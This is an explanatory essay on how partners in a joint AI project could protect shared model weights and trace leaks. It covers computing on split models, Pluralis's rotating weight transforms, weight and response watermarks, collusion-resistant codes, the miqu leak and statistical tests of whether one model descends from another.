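In principle the partners could avoid decryption by calculating with the shares, a technique called secure multi-party computation. Suppose they have a second secret, 4, split with the line 4 + 3x into shares of 7, 10 and 13. Each partner adds its two shares, and modulo 17 the results are 2, 12 and 5. These are shares of 9, the sum of the two secrets, and no partner has learned either secret. Multiplying two secrets is harder because the partners have to exchange messages, and the comparisons that a language model makes between multiplications require even more messages.

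Computing on a split model is far too slow if the model is large. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. (A token is a word or part of one.) At that speed, a 400-token answer would take about 33 hours. Newer systems running on GPUs are much faster on small models. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that takes about three seconds and 2.4 GB of traffic between two servers to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about 340 million parameters. But this system normally treats the weights as public and hides only the user's question, which is the opposite of what partners in a joint project want. It also assumes that the two servers do not collude.

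Adding partners slows inference further. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that, with tiny models, going from two parties to five raised the time per answer from under a second to several seconds, even without network delay. Nine governments could not realistically run a trillion-parameter model this way at present.

### Stages that stop fitting together

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try a method with much less overhead in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They work at Pluralis Research, which wants to let strangers train a large model together over the internet and share the income from it. This only makes sense if no participant can leave with a copy of the model.

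Pluralis's system cuts the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers. A participant holds one stage in plaintext, runs it on the numbers it receives from the previous stage and passes the results on. Nobody has the whole model at any one moment. But a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had copied every stage, so Pluralis keeps changing the stages without changing the model's answers.

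Let V be the last matrix of weights in one stage and U the first matrix in the next. Some data X passes through both, which gives XVU. Now pick a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹. Multiplying by T and then by T⁻¹ changes nothing, so

XVU = X(VT)(T⁻¹U)

The first participant replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. They repeat this thirty seconds later with a new T.

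Suppose V and U are single numbers instead of matrices, with V = 6 and U = 5, so their product is 30. After a first step with T = 2, the two participants hold 12 and 2.5. After a second step with T = 4, they hold 48 and 0.625. The product is 30 each time. But an attacker who saved the first stage after step one and the second stage after step two has 12 and 0.625, which multiply to 7.5 because the factor of 4 from the second step is missing. In a model with a billion parameters, the missing factor at each boundary is a matrix with about 4 million entries.

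Language models usually add a layer's input to its output, which ties together the changes at the two ends of a stage. According to Long and colleagues, an attacker therefore needs every stage from within three consecutive steps. The window is three steps wide because a participant sees the current T and can use it to convert a stage by one step.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested accuracy on two small public models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After 10,000 changes, the perplexity of both models had moved by less than 0.01 with 32-bit weights. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. Applying the changes to a more precise copy kept on disk fixed the problem. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover about three and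 a half days, but the paper's error estimate grows slowly enough that accuracy should also hold for a year.

The changes add little overhead. When the model was answering questions, they added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. In training, they added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to memory. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, finished training with error scores within 0.01 of those reached without the changes. These runs used the Muon optimiser. Adam, a more common choice, also keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring loses the signs, so participants can't convert this average when the weights change, and a project that normally trains with Adam would have to switch optimisers.

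The researchers then tested how much training an attacker would need to repair a mismatched model. They mismatched every boundary between layers in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, then trained it further. Before this training, the model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach the same level from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%.

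For the chance that an attacker collects a matching set, the paper gives the approximation

(*T* − 2)(3*pR*)^*S*

where *T* is now the number of time steps, *p* is the attacker's share of all the machines, *R* is the number of copies of each stage that run side by side, and *S* is the number of stages. The chance of catching a given stage within three steps is roughly 3*pR*. The attacker has to catch all *S* of them, and there are *T* − 2 windows in which to do it. Suppose that an attacker controls a thousandth of the machines, and that the model has 16 stages with 10 copies of each. Then 3*pR* is 0.03, and 0.03 to the power of 16 is about 4.3 × 10⁻²⁵. Over a million steps, nearly a year, the chance of success is about 4 in 10¹⁹.

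If the stages didn't change, the attacker could combine copies made at any time. If the system also reassigned machines at random at every step, the attacker would have a 99.9% chance of seeing every stage within 1,000 steps, or a little over eight hours.

### Why the odds are different for nine governments

The approximation holds only while 3*pR* is small, and the paper suggests keeping it below about 0.2. With ten copies of each stage, that requires at least 150 participants of equal size. With nine equal founders, *p* is 1/9 and 3*pR* is 3.3, so the formula returns a number in the trillions, which cannot be a probability.

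If the system assigned stages to machines at random, the exact version of the calculation would give each of the nine founders a 62% chance of seeing all 16 stages within any three steps (a minute and a half). A founder with half the machines, like the United States in MacAskill's plan, would have a 98% chance of holding every stage at any given moment. That founder could copy them all at once, and they would fit together. Pluralis's design explicitly assumes that every attacker is small, so this is not a flaw in the design.

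A joint project could instead give each founder one stage permanently, and the paper mentions a rule of this kind. No founder would then see another's weights in normal operation. But the model would stop whenever one founder withdrew, so every member would have a veto, as in the cryptologists' election. The model would also be awkward to inspect. Its weights change 2,880 times a day, and each change gives them a new hash, so a register of hashes would be out of date within half a minute. Long and colleagues also warn that their method interferes with safety evaluations that require access to the model's internals.

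The changes would also do little against a founder that held the same stage for months. In the example with single numbers, anyone who saved the first stage twice, as 12 and then as 48, can divide 48 by 12 to recover the factor of 4. The same should work with matrices once training is over, because the underlying weights no longer change. A founder could also save each T instead of deleting it, and the other founders could not prove it. Two neighbours who had copied their stages in different months could then fit them together.

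### How far the repair figure can be trusted

The 60% figure suggests that stolen stages are worth less than half of a finished model, but there are several reasons not to rely on it for a large joint project.

The largest models in the experiments had around a billion parameters, a thousandth of the size discussed here, and all the experiments were simulations on single machines. Nobody knows how the compute needed for repair changes with model size. The test also mismatched every boundary between layers. Nine founders holding one stage each would have only eight boundaries between them, in a model that might have a hundred layers. Repairing eight mismatched boundaries probably takes much less compute, though no one seems to have measured it.

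The 60% figure applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried. A cleverer attacker might freeze all the stolen weights, insert one unknown matrix at each boundary and train only those matrices, which would amount to about 5% of the weights in the billion-parameter Llama model. This attack might fail, because finding the right matrices through a deep stack of layers could be difficult, but it would be worth testing before anyone relied on the defence.

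Whether an attack is practical also depends on who is paying. Long and colleagues consider an attack impractical for most groups once it costs more than a tenth of the original training. A tenth of the $2.8 billion run projected for 2027 is $280 million, which many governments could afford. Even if the attack cost 60% of the original training, a government would pay $1.7 billion and save $1.1 billion compared with training a model from scratch.

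### When partners pool what they hold

All of these schemes fail if enough partners work together. Six founders could combine their key shares on a laptop and decrypt a stored copy of the weights. The other three wouldn't notice, because their shares would still work and the encrypted file wouldn't change. If the founders hold stages of the model instead, all nine would have to cooperate to get an exact copy.

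Eight parts might be enough for a usable copy. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a way to continue training after a run loses a whole stage of the model and has no backup. The method replaces the missing stage with a weighted average of the two neighbouring stages, then resumes training. It was tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters in six stages, each with a 16% chance of failing in any hour. After 30,000 training steps, the model's perplexity was 17.59, or 17.07 with an improved version of the method, compared with 16.07 for a run without failures. The method can't recover two neighbouring stages lost together, and the first and last stages need special preparation during training.

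These were ordinary models without Pluralis's changes, so eight colluding founders would first have to undo the changes on either side of the gap. The two neighbouring founders could do this if they had kept their records. The eight would also need to pay for more training, and a single average may repair a trillion-parameter model less well than a small one. Even so, one founder's refusal to collude may not protect the model.

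Penalties might discourage collusion. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes in which a conspirator can publish a cryptographic proof that exposes the others. If each founder had put down a deposit, the informer could be rewarded and the others could lose theirs. The conspirators can respond by making their own deposits, which they forfeit if they inform. The paper proves that no scheme can be unconditionally secure against conspirators who organise themselves this way, even if informing is anonymous and exposes everyone involved. It also constructs a scheme that still works when the conspirators' deposits are larger than the official ones by a factor roughly equal to the threshold. With a threshold of six and official deposits of $100 million, the conspirators' deposits would be about $600 million.

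This could work for companies, but governments that expected the model to decide a war or an election would probably forfeit any deposit they had been willing to make, and allies can punish an informer in ways that no protocol can account for. A successful conspiracy also leaves each member with a complete, working copy. If one of these copies later leaks, it can't be traced to a particular member unless the weights carry some mark that survives the colluders' attempts to remove it.

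## Marks that show whose copy leaked

A joint project can give each partner a copy of the model with its own hidden code, called a recipient mark. If a copy turns up on a stranger's server, the other partners can read the mark and learn whose copy it was. The mark should not noticeably change the model's behaviour, and it should survive whatever a partner normally does to a model. Models also have similarities that nobody planted, but these can't show whose copy leaked because all the partners' copies share them.

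Most of the research aims to protect commercial products, and much of it only helps a company prove that it owns a model. That proof alone is of little use to partners in a joint project, who already know who made the model. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification as distinct capabilities.

### Weights, answers and text

A weight mark is a pattern in the model's numbers, and reading it usually requires the file. A response mark is an unusual answer to a secret question, so an inspector can look for it by sending questions to a suspicious online service. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in everything the model writes, and an inspector needs only a long enough sample of the text. (The names are not standard. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts weight marks as a form of "invasive model fingerprinting".)

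The best-known text watermark uses a secret key to label part of the vocabulary green at each step, and the software that picks the next word then favours green ones. Companies already use text watermarks commercially, and *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tests versions that carry up to 64 bits, enough to identify a user. Adding the watermark through software suits a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers. But a partner that has the weights can run them with software that doesn't add the watermark, as *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) points out. Researchers can train the model itself to favour green words, but such watermarks have turned out to be fragile.

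Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added response marks to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by training it to give particular answers to as many as 24,576 secret questions, with little loss on standard tests. The questions look ordinary, and each answer begins with a word that was plausible but unlikely under the original model, with an average probability of 1.4%.

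### Writing a code into the weights

Weight marks go back to Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. Their method starts with a list of weights from one layer of the network, *w*₁ to *w*ₘ (strictly, these are averages over groups of weights). The owner also generates a secret table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit of the code. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies every weight by the corresponding number in row *j* and adds up the results:

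*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the weights are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and the rows of X are (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 3). The weighted sums are 1.1 and −0.4. The first is positive and the second negative, so the code is 10. If the third weight rises to 0.4, the sums become 1.5 and 0.2, and the code becomes 11. Nobody can tell which code the weights contain without X.

Changing the weights directly in this way damages a finished model. When Uchida and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, its error rate rose from 8.04% to 10.57% before every bit read correctly. They got better results by adding the mark during training. Training normally minimises a measure of the model's mistakes, E₀. They minimised E₀ + λE_R instead, where λ is a small constant and

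E_R = −Σⱼ [*b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ)]

Here *b*ⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and *y*ⱼ is the sum for row *j* squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty E_R is large when a bit is read wrongly and close to zero when it is clearly read as intended. A neural network has many sets of weights that perform about equally well, so training can find one that also contains the code. The researchers put 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights, and the classifier's error rate was 7.97%, slightly lower than without the mark.

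They also suggest fine-tuning a finished model with a different code for each recipient. A joint project could use this to make nine copies from one training run.

### The chance of a false match

An unrelated model also yields a string of bits, because each sum is either negative or not. If X and the code are random, each bit has an even chance of matching, so the probability that an unrelated model matches a particular 64-bit code is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. With nine partners, each with their own code, the probability that it matches any of the codes is at most 9 × 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

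Inspectors would have to tolerate a few errors, since fine-tuning or compression can flip some bits. If they accept up to eight wrong bits out of 64, the probability of a false match with any of the nine codes rises to at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 400 million, which is still small enough to ignore.

For response marks, Nasery and colleagues choose each answer at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should give the chosen answer at most a third of the time. If an inspector asks 100 secret questions and requires at least 60 matches, their bound puts the chance of a false match below one in a million.

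These figures cover only accidents. They don't cover a partner that learns another's code and plants it deliberately.

### A method for current language models

Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model separately for every recipient would be expensive. Liu and colleagues avoid this with PPMoE, a method for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

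In the standard version, a recipient's code has 16 positions, each with four possible values, so there are 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible codes. Each position has its own secret trigger, a rare string of characters. For each of the 64 combinations of position and value, the owner trains an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights. When a prompt starts with a position's trigger, the adapter makes the router pick a particular expert that it would otherwise seldom use, and the choice of expert reveals the value.

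The owner trains the adapters only once, which took about two hours on one GPU for a model with 16 billion parameters. To make a copy, the owner then chooses one adapter for each of the 16 positions and adds them to the original weights. This took 3.2 seconds on a desktop processor.

An inspector who has the suspect file can enter the triggers and watch which experts the router picks, or compare the file with the unmarked original to see which adapters it contains. Both methods recovered every code correctly in 50 copies of each of five models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. When the researchers could only send questions and read the answers, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials, using 128 questions per trial.

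Liu and colleagues call the loss of quality negligible, and on average the marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on four tests. But some scores fell by more than the average. One model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, and another's on a mathematics test fell from 67.4% to 62.7%. Partners that had each paid for a share of the model would probably want to test their own copies before accepting them.

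### When partners compare copies

All the copies come from the same original, so two partners that compare theirs will find differences wherever their marks differ. Suppose one has the code 0011 and the other 0101. They can see that the second and third positions differ, but they can't tell that the first and last positions carry marks. They could mix the two copies to produce one with the code 0111, and if a third partner has that code, that partner would be blamed for the leak.

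Collusion-resistant codes make it likely that any mixture of partners' copies can still be traced to someone who helped make it. They rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can't change a position where all their copies agree.

Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe an early code by Boneh and Shaw. For four partners, it has three blocks of positions:

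| Partner | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all ones | all ones | all ones |
| B | all zeros | all ones | all ones |
| C | all zeros | all zeros | all ones |
| D | all zeros | all zeros | all zeros |

The owner shuffles all the positions into a secret order. Only B's copy has different values in blocks 1 and 2, so colluders without it can't tell those blocks apart and have to treat them alike. If a leaked copy has far more ones in block 2 than in block 1, B almost certainly took part. The drawback is the mark's length, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of partners. In Boneh and Shaw's version for a limited number of colluders, the length grows with the fourth power of that limit.

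Tardos reduced the fourth power to a square by using more randomness. For every position, the owner picks a secret probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each partner a one with that probability. After a leak, the owner scores each partner on the positions where the leaked copy has a one. The partner gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points for each of these positions where it also has a one, and loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points where it has a zero. A shared one earns more points the rarer it is, with almost ten for a one that only 1% of partners would get. Innocent partners score zero on average, and the owner accuses anyone who scores above a set threshold.

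With *n* partners, up to *c* colluders and a probability of at most ε of accusing anyone innocent, Tardos's code needs a length of

*m* = 100*c*²⌈ln(*n*/ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For nine partners, three colluders and a one-in-a-million risk, ln(9,000,000) is 16.01, which rounds up to 17. The length is then 100 × 9 × 17 = 15,300 bits. For six colluders, enough to unlock the weights under Forethought's plan, it is 61,200.

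Blayer and Tassa prove that codes about a quarter of those lengths are enough, and in their simulations a sixteenth worked. Nuida's *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (2010) presents a code designed for up to three colluders. By its formula, nine partners would need only about 220 bits for a one-in-a-million chance of any tracing error.

Even 15,300 bits is tiny compared with a trillion weights, but current methods write far fewer. PPMoE's standard code holds 32 bits, and *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that existing marks may be too short for codes of this kind. The marking assumption is also doubtful for weights, because a partner can alter any number in its file. Nuida mentions a way to tolerate a limited number of such changes, but a code that does so would have to be longer than the formula gives.

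PPMoE generates its codes in Tardos's style, but its evidence on collusion comes from tests in which groups of recipients averaged their copies. With 100 recipients, it identified every member of groups of up to 20 and at least one member of groups of up to 30. Identifying colluders among nine partners should be much easier, since nine partners can form only 84 groups of three. The tests did not include other ways of combining copies.

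Nasery and colleagues assign each secret question to a random selection of recipients. With more than 2,048 questions in total, or about 500 per copy, this method identified one of three colluders almost every time. The number of questions their proof requires grows nearly 28,000-fold from three colluders to six. They consider large groups of colluders unlikely because running six models costs six times as much as running one. That cost is a plausible deterrent for companies competing on price, but a government might well pay it.

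### How well marks survive normal use

A partner may fine-tune or compress its copy for legitimate reasons, so a useful mark has to survive both. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, tested a watermark in the model's weights with a separate key for each user. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested a text watermark trained into the weights.

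| Mark | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight mark, image classifier (Uchida and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | No wrong bits out of 256 |
| Same | Setting 80% of the marked layer's weights to zero | 2 wrong bits out of 256 |
| Weight mark, 2 to 8 billion parameters (Guo and colleagues) | Compression to 8 bits | Detected in 100% of cases |
| Same | Compression to 4 bits | 100%, but 84% for the smallest model |
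| PPMoE, 7 to 31 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | At least 98% of positions correct |
| Same | Compression to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method | 100% of positions correct |
| 1,024 secret questions (Nasery and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 77% still got the marked answer |
| 8,192 secret questions (same) | Fine-tuning | Over 60% |
| Text watermark in the weights (Scharff and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Detection fell from about 98% of texts to 15–40% |

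Weight marks look much sturdier than text watermarks here, but the tests were not equally hard. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on only 600 texts (300 steps of two texts each), while a ministry adapting a model to its national language might use millions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 100,000 texts, five times over. They calculate that the right user's key would then still work 99.96% of the time on the better models. With 100,000 users, they put the chance of any wrong key matching at 0.007%.

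Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, badly weakens text watermarks. Scharff and colleagues countered this by simulating merges while training the watermark into the model. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. For weight marks, the nearest equivalent is averaging marked copies. Guo and colleagues could still detect as many as eight users in an averaged model with their best settings, but fewer with other settings.

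None of these models has more than 31 billion parameters. The researchers also mostly considered ordinary thieves rather than states. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume that the adversary can't afford to train an equivalent model or distil one on a large scale. A state might be able to do both, and a mark in a model's weights doesn't carry over to a distilled copy.

### The miqu leak

A copy of a marked model leaked in January 2024. On or about 28 January, someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and a link appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, in most early tests. Users noticed that it took prompts in Mistral's format and guessed that the name stood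 for "Mistral quantized".

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January (date from TechBriefly, 2024) that the leaked model was Mistral's. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working with a few selected customers.

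Within about three days, Mistral said publicly that the leak came from a customer's employee. Mensch didn't explain in his statement how Mistral knew, what kind of watermark the model had, or whether each customer had a different one, so it is unclear whether the watermark identified the source. With only a few customers, Mistral could have found the source by asking around, or the customer could have admitted it. The case is good evidence that people with legitimate access leak models and that at least one developer marks the weights it hands out, but not that a mark has ever identified a leaker.

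Identifying the source also didn't remove the model from circulation. The files were still on Hugging Face when VentureBeat published its story, and someone had already made an unquantised version. In his comment on the page, Mensch suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution".

### A copy in a vault

An inspector can read a mark only in a copy that has surfaced. Even if the drive in the safe, from the earlier example, had a perfect recipient mark, nobody outside would know the drive exists. The same is true of a model that a ministry runs on a closed network, because outsiders can't send it secret questions or read what it writes. Marks may discourage a partner from selling or publishing its copy, but they give it little reason not to keep one.

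An ordinary recipient mark also can't distinguish a partner's hidden copy from its declared one, because both have the same code. A new mark for every delivery would fix this, and PPMoE makes that easy. Suppose the copy delivered on 4 March has its own code, and the partner reports destroying it on 1 June. If a service starts giving answers with that code in August, some copy survived the reported destruction. The register would need a separate hash for each marked version.

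The mark also shows whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If a spy steals Japan's copy and publishes it, the mark will point to Japan. The other partners should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate, as they would a discrepancy in the register.

### Who can hold the marking key?

Liu and colleagues assume that a single owner keeps the unmarked model, the list of codes and the secret triggers. This makes sense for a company with customers. In a joint project, a partner with all three could leak the unmarked model, which contains no code to identify the leaker. It could also recreate another partner's marked copy exactly and leak that. A partner accused of a leak could then say it had been framed, and the others couldn't tell whether that was true.

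Collusion-resistant codes don't stop whoever holds the key from framing a recipient. Some are frameproof, which *PSUM* (2017) defines as preventing a limited group of buyers from framing someone outside the group, but the key holder can frame someone without combining any copies. Cryptographers usually address this with asymmetric fingerprinting, in which the recipient contributes a secret to its own mark and the distributor never sees the finished copy. If the secret turns up in a leaked copy, the distributor can't have planted it. *PSUM*, which deals with films and other media, mentions two such schemes that use collusion-resistant codes, but warns that combining the two techniques is difficult.

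*ZK-Trace* is closer to a joint project because its participants train a model together. According to the paper, two earlier systems, FedTracker and DUW, rely on a trusted party to assign the marks. *ZK-Trace* combines tracing with zero-knowledge credentials, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. It is applied to monitoring interference with satellite navigation, a very different setting from a trillion-parameter language model.

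A joint project could probably do better with methods it may already be using. The partners could agree on a marking program and run it on attested hardware. The program would draw the codes at random, encrypt each marked copy for its recipient, and split the list of codes so that any six of nine partners could rebuild it. It would also hash each code together with a long random number, to prevent guessing, and publish the hashes so that nobody could alter the list after a leak. Finally, it would wipe the unmarked model. The partners would still have to trust the chips, and six of them could still work together to frame another.

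To make framing harder, each partner could give the program its own secret table X, and the program could write a separate mark for each table into every copy. An accusation would then require several marks to agree. Nine marks in one copy might disturb one another, though some evidence is encouraging. When Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit mark to a layer, it flipped 30.9% of the first mark's bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in one with 2,304.

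Testing for a response mark also gives away part of the secret. Nasery and colleagues advise assuming that a question becomes public, and therefore useless, once someone has used it in a test. A model with 24,576 secret questions would allow 245 tests of 100 questions each, which should be plenty if the partners don't test every new model they come across.

Leaks are harder to trace to partners that help train the model, because they normally handle the weights before anyone marks them. *BlackCATT* (2026) tries to mark each participant's copy during joint training. It acknowledges that a participant could keep a version from an earlier round, which would perform slightly worse and carry a weaker mark. If such a copy leaks, the partners may have to rely on its similarities to the finished model.

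## Tests of whether one model descends from another

Suppose a partner leaves the project and, a year later, launches a language model that it says it trained from scratch. The other partners suspect that the new model started from the shared model. A recipient mark won't help if the partner took a checkpoint before anyone marked it. But trained models also have model fingerprints, which are traits that nobody planted and that tend to survive further training. (*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* calls these "intrinsic" to distinguish them from planted fingerprints.) The other partners need to know whether the two models are more alike than coincidence can explain.

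A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the partner trained its model independently. A test statistic measures how alike the two models are, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is very small, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training started from separately drawn random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). This definition suits a search for copied files but not a search for distilled models.

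### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. Two models that started from separate random weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, whereas fine-tuning a model leaves its units where they were.

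In a layer with eight units, for example, the tester pairs each unit in the shared model with the most similar unit in the suspect model, using each unit once. If the models are independent, all 40,320 possible orders of the matches are equally likely. One order is perfect and seven have a single swap of neighbours, so the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 7 has a p-value of 8 ÷ 40,320, or about 0.0002. A layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 14,336 units, so a real match can be far stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues score the order with a rank correlation and combine the p-values from all the layers.

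The test was run on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values close to zero. One of the derived models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent. The test also confirmed that miqu, the leaked Mistral model, descends from Llama 2.

To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models from different random weights, on the same data in different orders. They applied four statistics at four points in training. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

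A partner that knows about this test can shuffle the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which relies on each unit having two sets of incoming weights that must stay together. The tester matches the units on one set, then on the other, and checks whether the two orders agree. Shuffling changes both orders in the same way, so they still agree. This version has no guaranteed p-value, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. It still worked after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 blocks of hidden units and retrained that block from scratch.

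Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the models' embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that represent each token. They calculate the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's, and score how closely it resembles a simple reordering of the coordinates. With *n* coordinates and a score of *c*, the p-value is at most roughly

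*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

In one experiment, researchers deleted the 896-coordinate embeddings of a small Qwen model, gave it a different vocabulary and retrained it. The score on the embedding test was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, which was not significant, and 325.9 after 12 billion, for a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. A tester who looked only at the embeddings after 1.6 billion tokens would have missed the connection, although most of the other weights came from the original.

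On LeaFBench, a public set of test cases, Zhang and Goldstein's method classified every pair correctly, while four earlier methods scored between 81.2% and 99.6%. In *AWM*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also report perfect scores for their method, on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Finding no false alarms in 90 pairs is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

### What a small p-value means

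A p-value of 0.01 means that one independent model in a hundred would give such a result, not that the partner is 99% likely to be guilty. A tester who checks 200 innocent models at that threshold should therefore expect two false alarms. The weight tests give p-values so small that coincidence is no longer a serious explanation, and the remaining doubt is about whether the tests' assumptions hold. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove requires assumptions only about how one of the two models was trained. That can be the shared model, so the project doesn't have to trust the suspect's records to rule out a false alarm.

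Rejecting independence also doesn't show how the models are related. The suspect could be a fine-tuned version of the shared model, or both could descend from a third. Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, and Zhang and Goldstein can't reconstruct family trees. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) addresses the harder problem of identifying the direct parent when the candidates include siblings and more distant relatives. Its benchmark has only 22 documented parent–child pairs, 15 of which have the best grade of public evidence.

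The date the partner made its new model also matters. Suppose the partner reported destroying its only copy of the shared model on 1 June, and a test shows that its new model descends from the shared one. The partner may have kept a copy after 1 June, or it may have made the new model in April, while it still lawfully held the original. In the second case, it failed to declare a derivative but told the truth about destroying its copy.

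### Testing through questions

If the partner only offers its model as an online service, the tester has to rely on the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to several models and counts how often each produces the same next token as the suspect. The test avoids prompts with an obvious continuation. To measure how much agreement is normal, it includes control models known not to be the suspect's ancestors.

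As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect agrees with the shared model on 40% of them. For a control that agrees on 33%, the test statistic is

z = (0.40 − 0.33) ÷ √(2 × 0.365 × 0.635 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.25

where 0.365 is the average of the two rates and 0.635 is one minus that average. A z of 3.25 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0006. The tester repeats this for each control. Because several comparisons give chance more opportunities, the limits for the smaller p-values are stricter than the usual 0.05.

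| Control | Agreement with the suspect | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| B | 30% | 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| C | 24% | below 10⁻¹³ | 0.017 |

All three p-values are below their limits, so the test concludes that the suspect descends from the shared model.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 5–10% of the accusations were wrong (90–95% precision), and the test missed 10–20% of the true descendants (80–90% recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because a more sensitive test also detects similarities unrelated to descent.

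The controls made a much bigger difference. With only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, a mixed group that included medical and coding models. If none of the controls is a coding model, any two coding models look similar enough to suggest that one descends from the other.

Precision also depends on the share of descendants in the pool, and most models in these benchmarks were derived from others. Suppose a test catches 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If the partners check 200 models and four are descendants, they should expect the test to flag about three descendants and ten other models.

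Other query tests have had mixed results. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested 165 models on a commercial service. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. One company's flagship model was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. The method was much worse at tracing families. It put 59.5% of models in the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses patterns connected with refusing requests, traced all 76 derived models to the correct one of six families. But the method always picked the best match among the six, and a tester investigating a partner also needs to be able to conclude that a model comes from none of them.

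A partner could also train its model to answer differently, or filter out suspicious prompts. Nikolić and colleagues do not study such countermeasures, and *Stemma* (2026), another query test, assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. These methods may therefore work well against a careless company but poorly against a government that has studied them.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a little-known group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training.

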